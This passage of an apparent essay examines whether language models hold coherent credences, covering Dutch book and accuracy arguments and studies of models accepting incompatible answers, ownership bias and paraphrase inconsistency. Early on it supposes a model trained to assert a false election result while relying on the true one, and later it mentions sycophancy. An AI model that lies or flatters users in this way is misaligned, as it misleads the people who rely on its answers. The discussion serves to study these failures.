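Temperature raises a smaller problem. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 at temperature 1 gives it 0.75 at temperature 2 and about 0.99 at temperature 0.5, so its credence would depend on a setting that the user chooses. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which developers trained the model, usually 1, as the least arbitrary choice, which seems right. For a model that reasons before it answers, the probability of assent is the sum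 of the probabilities of all reasoning texts that end in agreement, so one has to estimate it from samples.

The most important limit, which Hofweber and colleagues state themselves, is that the formula captures only revealed belief, the belief shown in a model's replies, so it fails for a model that lies. Suppose a developer trained a model to answer "yes" whenever someone asks whether Trump won in 2020, but the model still relied on Biden's victory in everything else it wrote. The formula would assign the model a high credence that Trump won. Calling the reply a lie would require a way to establish the model's belief independently of its replies, and Hofweber and colleagues think it unclear whether there is one.

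Researchers have looked for such a belief inside the network by training small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations. These probes can predict better than chance whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street accept this as some evidence, but they point out that it doesn't show that the internal state is a belief, let alone one that comes in degrees. A state resembling a desire would pass the same test if its content were usually true. They conclude that it is plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

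### The rules for credences

The view that credences ought to obey the axioms of probability is known as probabilism. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, lists three laws. A proposition of the form "p or not p" has a credence of 1. No credence is below 0. And if two propositions are incompatible, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the two credences. (The last law also covers longer lists of propositions.) Two consequences matter for contradictory answers:

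cr(not p) = 1 − cr(p)

cr(p) + cr(q) ≤ 1, if p and q are incompatible

Double rejection breaks the first rule and double acceptance breaks the second.

A credence from the Minimal Assent Connection always lies between 0 and 1, because it is a share of a total. Credences can still break both of these rules, because the model answers each question separately. Hofweber and colleagues could have prevented this for negations by counting every "no" to "Did Biden win?" as a "yes" to "Did Biden not win?". They chose not to, since in their view a rational believer's assent to "not p" should match its dissent from p, but this match is not part of what a credence is. The choice seems sensible, because a definition that made every model coherent about negations couldn't be used to test whether any of them is.

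### The Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the older argument for why credences should obey these rules, in the 1920s and 1930s. It concerns a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money for one side no matter what happens.

Imagine a ticket that pays one dollar if Biden won in 2020 and nothing if he didn't. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that he won should think 90 cents a fair price. A similar ticket on Trump is worth 70 cents to someone with a credence of 0.7. A bookmaker sells both tickets to the same person for $1.60:

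| What happened | Price of both tickets | Payout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden won | $1.60 | $1.00 | −$0.60 |
| Trump won | $1.60 | $1.00 | −$0.60 |
| Neither won | $1.60 | $0.00 | −$1.60 |

The buyer loses at least 60 cents in every case, and the bookmaker can arrange this without knowing anything about the election. Double rejection also guarantees a loss, but for the seller. Someone with a credence of 0.3 that Biden won and 0.4 that he didn't should be willing to sell both tickets for a total of 70 cents. One of them is certain to pay $1, so the seller loses 30 cents.

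A buyer with coherent credences can't face a sure loss. If the prices were 60 and 40 cents, the buyer would pay a dollar and get it back if either man had won, so a loss would be possible but not certain. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the general result in 1955. The result is essential to the argument, because a sure loss would be no reason to become coherent if coherent people faced one too.

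The argument assumes that a person with credence p in a claim should pay p dollars for a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true. It also assumes that someone who should pay X for one bet and Y for another should pay X + Y for both, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle.

Both premises are open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus home. He might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each but refuse to take both, because he could lose his bus fare. A person can also refuse to bet, or never meet a bookmaker. And if incoherence were bad only because it loses money, it would be good when a bookmaker took the other side of the same bets, since the incoherent person would then be certain to win.

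Defenders reply that the money only illustrates the fault. In the example, a person values a pair of tickets at $1.60 although the pair can never be worth more than a dollar. That valuation is mistaken even if nobody ever sells a ticket. The reply is persuasive, but it changes what the argument proves. It now shows a fault in credences combined with a way of valuing bets, so it would not apply to a believer that valued nothing.

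The size of the loss is still useful as a measure of incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treat a model's stated probabilities as prices and compute the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar of stakes. For credences of 0.9 and 0.7, the profit is 60 cents on two one-dollar tickets, or 0.30 per dollar. This is also the smallest change that would restore coherence, since at least one of the credences must change by 0.30 or more, and lowering both by 0.30 gives a coherent pair, 0.6 and 0.4. In their tests on stock returns, the averages for fifteen models ranged from about 0.002 to 0.2. They describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs.

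### The accuracy argument

Joyce thinks the Dutch book argument gives the wrong sort of reason for having coherent credences. It shows that incoherent credences are imprudent because they can lead to losing money, but not that they are bad as representations of how things are. He therefore looked for an argument based only on truth.

He starts by distinguishing a guess from an estimate. If a baseball player gets five hits, a guess of three is wrong, but an estimate of three is better than an estimate of two or nine. A credence is like an estimate. Only a credence of 0 or 1 can be exactly right, but any credence can be closer to the truth or further from it, where the truth counts as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one.

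The usual measure of the distance is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts. One takes the gap between each credence and the truth, squares it and adds up the results. (Some versions take the average instead, which makes no difference here.) Lower scores are better. If Biden won, credences of 0.9 and 0.7 score (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.7)² = 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.50. In this table a coherent pair does better in every case:

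| What happened | Score of 0.9 for Biden, 0.7 for Trump | Score of 0.6 for Biden, 0.4 for Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Biden won | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Trump won | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Neither won | 1.30 | 0.52 |

So a person with the incoherent pair can know, without any information about the election, that another pair is closer to the truth. This relies on the principle that it is irrational to choose one option when another is better whatever the facts turn out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* calls this principle Naive Dominance.

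The two credences add up to 1.6, and subtracting half the excess over 1 from each gives 0.6 and 0.4. To see why this works, one can plot the credence for Biden on one axis and the credence for Trump on the other. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent pairs fill the triangle between them. The point (0.9, 0.7) lies outside the triangle, and moving it straight to the nearest point in the triangle, (0.6, 0.4), brings it closer to all three corners. Moving a point that is already in the triangle takes it further from at least one corner, so no other pair is more accurate than a coherent one under all three outcomes.

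The same method works for double rejection. Credences of 0.3 in "Biden won" and 0.4 in "Biden did not win" add up to 0.7, which is 0.3 short of 1. Adding half the shortfall to each gives 0.45 and 0.55, and the score drops from 0.65 to 0.605 if he won and from 0.45 to 0.405 if he didn't.

Incoherent credences are worse than some coherent alternative, but they can be much better than others. Biden won, so the incoherent pair, 0.9 for Biden and 0.7 for Trump, scores 0.50, while a coherent model that gave 0.1 to Biden and 0.9 to Trump would score 1.62, where lower is better. The argument only rules out staying at 0.9 and 0.7. It doesn't recommend 0.6 and 0.4 to anyone who knows about the election, whose credences should be close to 1 and 0.

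The argument also depends heavily on the choice of the Brier score. Suppose we add up the gaps without squaring them. Then the two pairs in the table tie at 0.8 if Biden won and at 1.2 if Trump won, and the coherent pair is better only if neither did. No pair beats 0.9 and 0.7 in every case on this measure, because the credence for Biden would have to exceed the credence for Trump by more than 0.2 to do better if Biden won, and by less than 0.2 to do better if Trump won.

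Joyce saw that he couldn't just pick a convenient score, so he tried to derive the result from general conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy must meet. In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher objects that two of these conditions are implausible and that the argument fails without them.

A common defence of squaring is that the unsquared measure rewards exaggeration. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim would expect a better unsquared score from reporting 1 than from reporting 0.6, but would expect the best Brier score from reporting 0.6. Joyce warns, however, that expectations make proper sense only for people whose credences are already coherent, so using expected scores to justify coherence would be circular. The accuracy argument therefore depends on a view about what counts as closeness to the truth. It still suits a model better than the Dutch book argument does,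 because it needs no bets.

### Whether the rules apply to a model

Even if both arguments work for people, they may not apply to a language model. A toaster has no coherent opinions, and nobody holds this against it. Hofweber and colleagues call something arational if the norms of rationality don't apply to it, and irrational if they do apply and it breaks them. They argue that base models are arational and that some post-trained models are subject to the norms. The argument runs as follows:

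1. A belief is a state that is supposed to be true. Someone who falsely believes that he is the head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who imagines it has not.
2. The internal states of a base model are supposed to help it predict its training text, and they are good or bad according to how well they do this.
3. The training text contradicts itself, so a model that predicts it well may give a high probability both to a claim and to its negation.
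4. Training for truthfulness gives a model's internal states a new purpose, which is to be true.
5. Credences that are supposed to be accurate should be coherent, by Joyce's argument.

If the first three premises are right, a base model has no beliefs and does nothing wrong by accepting incompatible claims. If the first, fourth and fifth premises are right, a model trained for truthfulness can have beliefs, and those beliefs ought to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues assume that a model's internal states represent the world in some way, an assumption other philosophers dispute.

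One objection to the second premise is that getting the facts right is often the best way to predict text. A model that represents Biden as the winner will predict most news reports from 2021 better than one that doesn't. Hofweber and colleagues agree, but answer that truth is then only a means to prediction. If a simpler, false picture of the world predicted the text better, the model would be right to use it, whereas a false belief is mistaken even if it is useful.

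The election example supports them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the people who ask "Did Biden win?" in the training text get the answer "yes". Suppose also that people mostly ask "Did Trump win?" on forums where the regulars think he did, so 70% of them get a "yes" too. A base model that gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 matches the frequencies on both kinds of page. These predictions are coherent because the next word can be "yes" on both pages. A bookmaker who sold tickets on the next word at those prices could not guarantee a profit, since both tickets could pay. The two numbers are incoherent only if someone reads them as probabilities about who won the election.

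A base model's probabilities can still come close to coherence, even though they need not be coherent. Imran and colleagues (2025) found in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* that larger and more capable pre-trained models updated their probabilities more closely in line with Bayes' theorem.

### Objections to the case for post-trained models

The fourth premise needs the most defence. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward depends on people's ratings. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so if a rater thinks Trump won in 2020, the model is rewarded for saying so. This might suggest that the training aims at agreement with raters rather than truth.

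Hofweber and colleagues raise this worry themselves and leave it open, remarking that human perception raises a similar one, since our senses show us only how things appear. They could reply that the purpose of a process can differ from what it rewards on a given occasion. A schoolteacher with some false beliefs will mark some right answers wrong, but the pupils' answers are still supposed to be right, and the teacher would agree. Similarly, if the raters are instructed to reward true answers, a reward for "Trump won" is an error by the training's own standard.

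Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models trained on human feedback are trained for truthfulness, but this seems too general. Raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or pleasant to read, and some may reward them for being agreeable. The claim is stronger where the reward comes from checking answers against a reliable reference, and weak where it comes from users clicking on the reply they like better.

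Hofweber and colleagues mention two possible routes besides human feedback: choosing training text because it is true, and connecting a model to the world through something like a camera. In the first case, the text must be true by design, because a base model whose training text merely happened to be true would still have the purpose of predicting text.

Another difficulty is that the same model has been through both kinds of training, the first pushing it towards the contradictions in the text and the later one supposed to push it towards the truth. Hofweber and colleagues admit that we can't tell from today's models whether one that accepts both that Biden won and that Trump won has broken a rule of rationality or has done what it was first trained to do. They propose training a model from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction, and in a first experiment of this kind the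 model's probabilities tracked that amount.

The conflict makes a contradiction harder to explain, but it doesn't mean that the rule no longer applies. A witness who learned to talk from liars is still supposed to tell the truth in court. Developers also don't treat the two aims as equals. They use later training to change the probabilities that a model learned from the text, and they don't consider a chatbot faulty because it has become worse at predicting forum posts. When people use a model to get answers, predicting text is a means to that end, so it seems reasonable to judge the answers by the purpose of the later training.

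Another objection is that a model places no bets. It has no money to lose and arguably values nothing. This does seem to defeat the Dutch book argument as applied to the model, because even the versions that play down money need a believer who evaluates bets. But people who rely on the model can still lose money. A company that set its prices by asking the model one question at a time would do so exactly as the table shows, whether or not the model has credences. The objection doesn't affect the accuracy argument, but that argument applies only to something that is supposed to be accurate, so the question is again whether training gave the model that purpose.

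Post-trained models may still be incoherent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports that training on human feedback made confidence estimates more useful without restoring coherence.

### Changes of context and role

The rules so far concern a model's credences at one time. Switching also raises the question of whether a model must revise its credences by Bayes' rule. Hofweber and colleagues say that it need not, at least for now, because revision responds to evidence. People get evidence by perceiving the world or talking to others, but it's unclear what evidence would be for a language model.

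This seems too strict. When a user pastes an election report into a prompt, the report gives the model information much as it would a reader, and the tests by Imran and colleagues rely on prompts of this kind. If a prompt can contain evidence, a model trained for truthfulness should respond to a certified result and ignore a bank balance. If it can't, a model that switches from Biden to Trump after a new document breaks no rule for revising beliefs, although users would have good reason to complain.

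The prompt can also change the model's task. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving a model one role, such as weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within that role, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. This fits the argument from training, since what a model says while playing someone who disputes the result isn't supposed to be true.

If a model gives 0.9 for Biden and 0.7 for Trump, within one role and in the same wording, it may have incoherent credences, or the measurement may be poor, for instance because most of the replies were hedges or because the model tends to answer "yes" to any question. Rephrasing the questions, reversing them and counting the hedges will help to separate the two explanations. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* found very little exact coherence in probabilities estimated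 from models' internal activations, but usually only modest adjustments were needed to reach the nearest coherent set. Given those results, it makes more sense to ask how far a model's credences are from coherence than whether they are coherent. For 0.9 and 0.7, reaching the nearest coherent pair means lowering each number by 0.3, which is a large adjustment.

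## How often models accept or reject incompatible answers

The measured rates at which models accept both of two incompatible answers, or reject both, range from almost zero to more than 40%. These rates depend on the model, how researchers obtain the probabilities, who appears to have given the answer, and whether the model's context includes its earlier replies.

### Near-certainty about several answers at once

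Matta and colleagues tested how Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, handles remembered facts, using 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They sampled sixteen answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and obtained the model's confidence in each group. These confidences should add up to at most one, but their total differed from one by an average of 5.055 for stated confidence and 4.132 for yes-probability (here the probability of "true" against "false").

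A total can fall below one by at most one, so averages this large must come from totals far above one. A total of six requires at least six different answers, each with a confidence near 100%. In a hypothetical case of repeated double acceptance, a model asked for a minor politician's year of birth might answer 1931, 1934, 1938 and so on in different runs, and rate each year as almost certain.

Counting how often each answer occurs among the same sixteen gives a very different result. These frequencies must sum to one, so a model that says it is almost certain of each of six different years appears split between them when measured by frequency. Frequency was also more accurate, ranking a right answer above a wrong one 82.5% of the time, compared with 55.9% for stated confidence and 59.6% for yes-probability, where chance is 50%.

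Some of the excess may come from the method. A language model grouped the answers, and whenever it put two wordings of one answer into separate groups, that answer's confidence was counted twice. The totals also depend on how many different answers the model gives. Asked who won the 2020 US presidential election, most models would probably name Biden in all sixteen runs, so there would be one group and no conflict, however high the confidence. The result is best read as applying to questions that the model can't answer reliably.

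### Ownership bias

In the stated-confidence test, the model rated answers it had just given. This may have raised its ratings, because models tend to be more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, call this tendency ownership bias.

The researchers tested six open-weight models (two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each question has four options, one of which is correct. The researchers placed one option at a time in the conversation, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as a phrase from a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very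 high", which they converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

The four confidences should total 100%. Averaged over the six models, they totalled about 198% to 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own and about 135% to 243% when it appeared as the user's, depending on how the models were asked.

A model's confidences in incompatible answers are incoherent if they total more than 100%, but such a total doesn't prove that the model accepted two answers by giving each a confidence above 50%. Four confidences of 49%, for example, total 196%. If a model accepts at most one of the four options, its total for a question can't exceed 250%, with one option at 100% and the other three at 50%. If it accepts more, the total can reach 400%. For the average to reach 315%, the models must have accepted two or more options on over four questions in ten.

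Moving the same answer from the user's message to the model's reply raised the model's confidence in it by an average of 15.8 percentage points when measured by P(True), 18.1 by stated percentages and 26.8 by phrases. The increase varied widely between models, from 1.5 points for the larger Llama to 35 for the larger Qwen with stated percentages. In a hypothetical election example, a model might be 45% confident in "Donald Trump" when the user proposes it and 70% confident when the transcript shows the model proposing it.

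The researchers inserted every option in turn instead of letting the models choose, so three quarters of the models' "own" answers were wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident, since otherwise it would have answered differently. That inference is reasonable when the model picked the answer but fails when someone else inserted it. Another possibility is that the model is predicting how conversations go, since people usually stand by an answer they have just given.

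The wording may contribute too, since the question in the percentage test referred to "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, making them more confident in the user's answers.

The bias also appears outside multiple choice and beyond small open models. When models answered MMLU questions without being given options, the average increase in confidence was between 7.5 and 19.6 points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on the original multiple-choice questions, it was 7.6 points for P(True), 11.2 for percentages and 22.2 for phrases. These increases show that GPT-5.2's confidences are higher when the answers appear as its own, but not whether its four confidences total more than 100%.

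Whether the answer is the model's own or the user's can't be the whole explanation, because the totals also exceeded 100% for the user's answers. Post-training seems to be a larger cause. The researchers compared each post-trained model with its base model by expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For P(True) in the larger Llama, the error was 2.7 points in the base model and 7.4 after post-training. It rose to 11.3 when the post-trained model received the question in the usual chat format.

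One option in four is right, so the base model's average confidence can differ from 25% by no more than its calibration error. That error is low, so the four confidences for a question must have added up, on average, to between about 89% and 111%.

A model's probabilities can total close to 100% while barely separating right options from wrong ones. The smaller Gemma's base model had an even lower error of 2.1 points, but its average Brier score was 0.188, almost the same as the 0.1875 a model would score by giving 25% to every option. The larger Llama's base model scored 0.099, so its probabilities were informative. Base models also did badly when asked to write a percentage, with errors between 17 and 52 points, though the post-trained models in the chat format did worse, with errors between 41 and 71.

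### Rejecting a statement and its negation

The models in the ownership study accepted answers too often. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model about the same size as the larger Gemma, rejected answers too often when Li and colleagues read its yes-probabilities, but accepted them somewhat too often when it stated its probabilities.

The researchers used 160 items. A hundred were pairs of sentences, and the model had to decide whether the first made the second definitely true, definitely false or neither. The other sixty were medical research questions with passages from the relevant study, which could support yes, no or neither. Exactly one of the three labels applied to each item. For every label, the researchers asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and, in a separate prompt, "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave 480 pairs of questions.

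The prompt contained all the necessary information, so this tests how the model judges texts rather than whether it recalls facts. Some of the items are also debatable. For one sentence pair, about whether routine screening prevents substance abuse, 60 of 100 people chose contradiction, 37 neutral and 3 entailment. A careful reader could be unsure which label applies, but that doesn't justify rejecting both "the label is neutral" and "the label is not neutral".

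The researchers put the same questions to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text:

| System and measure | "Yes" to both | "No" to both | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, yes-probability | 4 | 196 | 280 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 47 | 10 | 423 |
| Jev, its own probabilities | 31 | 1 | 448 |

Qwen3.8-27B rejected both statements in 41% of pairs and accepted both in under 1% when acceptance was measured by the probability it assigned to "yes". When acceptance was measured by the probability it stated, those figures were 2% and 10%.

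Exactly one of the three labels applies, so the probabilities that the label is X should average one third across the labels, and the probabilities that it is not X should average two thirds. The model's yes-probabilities averaged about 0.24 for the plain statements and 0.50 for the negations, both too low, especially for the negations. Its stated probabilities averaged about 0.34 and 0.71, which is nearly right for the plain statements and a little high for the negations.

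The model tended to give a low probability to "yes" when a statement covered two of the three labels, whether or not the statement contained a negation. The yes-probability was low for "not X", even though the phrase "Is it true that" should have prevented the usual ambiguity of negative questions. It was even lower, averaging about 0.43, when the researchers asked whether the label was "either Y or Z", which means the same as "not X" when there are only three labels. The cause is unknown.

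Stated probabilities behave differently partly because they are coarse. The model had to write one number for "yes" and one for "no", and 70% of these probabilities were either 0.95 or 0.05. Giving 0.95 to a statement and 0.05 to its negation is coherent, but giving 0.95 to both makes the sum exceed one by 0.90. Only 12% of the stated pairs had sums more than 0.1 away from one, compared with 66.5% of the pairs of yes-probabilities, though the errors in those stated pairs tended to be large.

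Since only the reply format differed, Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the measurement rather than the model's underlying judgement. That seems right, and it means that a count such as 196 out of 480 depends on both the model and how its answers are measured.

The direction of the error also varies across studies that use yes-probabilities. Qwen3.8-27B's three yes-probabilities per item totalled 0.71 on average, while P(True) gave totals well above one in the ownership study. The two studies used different models and prompts. The ownership study presented each option as an answer someone had given, and Li and colleagues asked about each label without attributing it to anyone.

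Jev contradicted itself less when it was more confident about whether the label applied. The sum of its two probabilities for a pair differed from one by 0.142 on average when it was least confident, and by 0.018 when it was most confident. For Qwen3.8-27B's yes-probabilities, the differences were 0.296 and 0.272, so confidence had almost no effect on their size. Qwen did reject both statements less often when it was more confident, in 26% of the most confident pairs compared with 60% of the least confident. In many of the confident pairs, it gave "the label is X" a very low probability but "the label is not X" only a middling one.

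### Forecasts from newer models

Andrews and Sarkar scored fifteen models by a bookmaker's guaranteed profit. Several of the models were released in 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The researchers gave each model a stock's returns for the previous sixty trading days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. Each single range and each combination of two or three ranges counted as an event, for a total of fourteen. They asked each question in a separate session so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

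To find the profit, they solve a linear program, a standard method for finding the best value of a quantity under constraints that involve only sums and fixed multiples. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i and bᵢ the stake on it, which is positive for buying a bet and negative for selling one. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The program looks for the stakes that make t, the guaranteed profit, as large as possible while satisfying two conditions:

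Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t, for every outcome j

Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The first condition requires the bets to earn at least t whatever happens. The second caps the total stake, because otherwise making all the bets bigger would multiply any profit. If the largest possible t is zero, the probabilities are coherent.

In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should sum to 0.8167, but they sum to 0.7833. A bookmaker buys a third of a unit on each narrow range and sells a third of a unit on the wide one. The payouts cancel in every case, so the bookmaker's profit is a third of the difference, or about 0.011.

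GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had the lowest average profit (0.002067), and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest (0.1994). Accuracy varied far less, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

These profits limit double acceptances, though they don't measure how often they occur. If the probabilities of two incompatible claims sum to more than one, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit of at least half the excess. A profit of 0.002 therefore means that no such pair in the set sums to more than 1.004, so any double acceptance would be marginal. A profit of 0.2 would allow a probability of 0.7 for each of two incompatible claims.

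Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, much as a bank balance changed GPT-4o's answer about Mount Bartle Frere. The researchers added notes in which the user said, for example, that their phone battery was at 70%, or that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. The gut-feeling note was among the most damaging, and the worst note raised the profit about tenfold. Such a remark can cause double acceptance by pulling the probabilities of an event and its opposite towards 70%, so that their sum rises above one. Random variation between runs explains little of the incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repetitions.

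Forecasting differs from recalling a fact. Nobody knew the next day's return, so the model had to estimate its probability from a list of figures. A model could make such estimates poorly and still never accept two winners of a past election, or make them well and still accept two winners.

### GPT-5 on the 2020 election

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found almost no conflict between the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave to a claim and to its rival. The study repeated an experiment in which Americans had estimated, shortly before the 2020 election, how likely Biden and Trump each were to win certain states. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions 553 times, each time in the role of one of the original participants.

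The probabilities that Trump and Biden would win a given state should sum to 1, if one ignores other candidates. GPT-5's sums were off by 0.00004 on average, and the human participants' by 0.248. Errors as small as GPT-5's leave almost no room for rating both candidates likely to win or both unlikely to.

GPT-5 had instructions to answer as if the result were still unknown, so this wasn't a test of recall. It seems to have followed them at least partly, since in Georgia, which Biden won, it gave Trump a probability about ten percentage points higher than Biden's.

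The bigger problem is that GPT-5 could see its earlier answers. The researchers kept its seven latest questions and answers in the prompt to imitate human short-term memory. There were only six questions about single states, and they came first, so GPT-5's estimate for Trump in Ohio could already be in the prompt when it had to estimate Biden's chance there. It then only had to subtract that number from 100. This can help a lot, since GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence on the stock questions almost vanished when Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen into one prompt.

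GPT-5 did worse on combinations of states, which came after the single-state questions. In 18.8% of its judgements about two events both happening, it gave the combination a higher probability than one of its parts. It might have rated "Biden wins Ohio and Michigan" as more likely than "Biden wins Ohio", although the combination can't be more likely. Human participants made this error in 58.5% of cases. The error is incoherent, but it isn't double acceptance, because both claims can be true. GPT-5's probabilities for the four possible results in a pair of states still summed to one within about 0.001, but questions about the same pair came in the same block, so some of its earlier answers will have been in its context there too.

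Imannezhad and colleagues argue that coherence depends on how a model generates its probabilities, not on its memory of earlier answers. This claim is hard to maintain when the model can see its first answer and get the second by subtraction. GPT-5 also reasoned before answering, while Qwen3.8-27B ran with its reasoning switched off, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the models alone. In Andrews and Sarkar's separate sessions, all fifteen models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, had an average profit of at least 0.002.

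The strongest models may therefore seldom accept two incompatible claims, but the evidence for this comes from forecasts. Neither study measures how often a leading model of 2026 accepts two incompatible answers about a fact it has to recall.

### Different answers to different wordings

Earlier work tested whether models switch answers when the wording changes. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced ParaRel, which expresses each fact from Wikidata, a public database, as several sentences with a blank at the end. A model fills in the blank, and its consistency is the share of pairs of sentences about the same fact that get the same answer.

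Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, give the example of the painter Anne Redpath. The answer was Southampton after "Anne Redpath expired at", London after "Anne Redpath's life ended in" and Edinburgh, which is correct, after "Anne Redpath passed away in". They removed ambiguous entries from ParaRel and tested several models on the remaining 21,830 facts:

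| Model | Consistency between wordings | Correct with the standard wording | Correct with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 60% | 48% | 29% |
| LLaMA 7B | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA 65B | 71% | 75% | 43% |
| Atlas-large | 77% | 81% | 47% |

The largest LLaMA answered three quarters of the questions correctly in their standard wording, but fewer than half correctly in every wording. Increasing the model's size from 7 to 65 billion parameters raised consistency by only four percentage points. Atlas, which has under a billion parameters but looks up passages in Wikipedia before answering, was more consistent, though its answers still changed in almost a quarter of the comparisons between wordings.

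These figures overstate how often the models contradicted themselves. The scoring treated "Glasgow" and "Scotland" as different answers to where someone was born, although both can be right. Some of the test sentences were awkward, and the models did worse on those. The test records only the most probable answer, so it counts a change from 51% to 49% the same as one from 95% to 5%, although only the larger change is a real switch. All of these models are now old.

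More recently, Matta and colleagues gave Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking two wordings of each of 1,500 ParaRel facts and drew sixteen answers for each wording. The share of answers that agreed with the most common one differed between the two wordings by an average of 0.163.

This measure doesn't show whether the model switched answers, because it compares how often the most common answer appears under each wording and ignores what that answer is. Suppose fifteen of the sixteen answers are "Edinburgh" under one wording and fifteen are "London" under the other. The model has switched its most common answer, but the difference is zero because the share is 15/16 both times. If "Edinburgh" instead falls from fifteen answers to eleven and remains the most common, the difference is 0.25 even though the model hasn't switched.

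Chance also produces differences with so few samples. If the true share is 70% under both wordings, two sets of sixteen answers will differ by about 0.13 on average. The figure of 0.163 therefore can't be compared with the older consistency scores, and little of it may reflect real sensitivity to wording. The paper also doesn't establish whether larger models are steadier. Its results section describes smaller models as more sensitive to changes in the prompt, but its discussion describes the problem as getting worse with size within the Llama 3 family.

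## Where the rival answers come from

The test results so far don't show why a model gives high probability to two incompatible answers. Its training text may contain both answers or neither, the prompt may make one of them more likely, and some models tend to answer "yes" or "no" whatever the question.

### Training text that contradicts itself

A hypothetical training corpus contains 100 documents about the 2020 US presidential election. Seventy name Joe Biden as the winner and thirty name Donald Trump, and every reader knows that the thirty are wrong.

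Training penalises the model for each document by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the name on the page. If the model gives Biden a probability of q and Trump the rest, the average penalty, known as the cross-entropy loss, is:

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

| Probability for Biden | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

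The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where 0.7/q equals 0.3/(1 − q), so the training objective favors splitting probability between the two answers. A model that gave the true winner 0.99 would have more than twice the loss of one that gave him 0.70, because the loss depends only on how often each name appears in the documents and not on who won.

It doesn't reward double acceptance in the same way. If every document answered both "Did Biden win?" and "Did Trump win?", and none said "yes" to both, the shares of "yes" answers to the two questions could not add up to more than one. Contradictory text leads to double acceptance only if different documents raise the two questions, as in the earlier example of forums whose regulars think Trump won.

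Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models match such frequencies. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He added up the probabilities of the correct solution and of every wrong solution his error generator could produce. A model that matched the frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of that total.

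When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got 43.5% to 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. Most of the shortfall arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Among solutions of equal length, the correct one got 46.7% to 49.3%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%, but smaller models did not favor it. In another set of models, with up to three billion parameters, the correct solution got about 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against a consistent rule.

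"Trump won in 2020" is a consistent error, since all thirty documents make the same false claim. If Krestnikov's result carries over, the training objective by itself would do little to reduce that answer's share of the probability. If each document had named a different losing candidate as the winner, those answers would probably lose some of their share. His models were small, and in most of the tests they learned only mathematics. Consistency also isn't the full explanation, because one consistent false rule of a different design lost ground to the correct answer.

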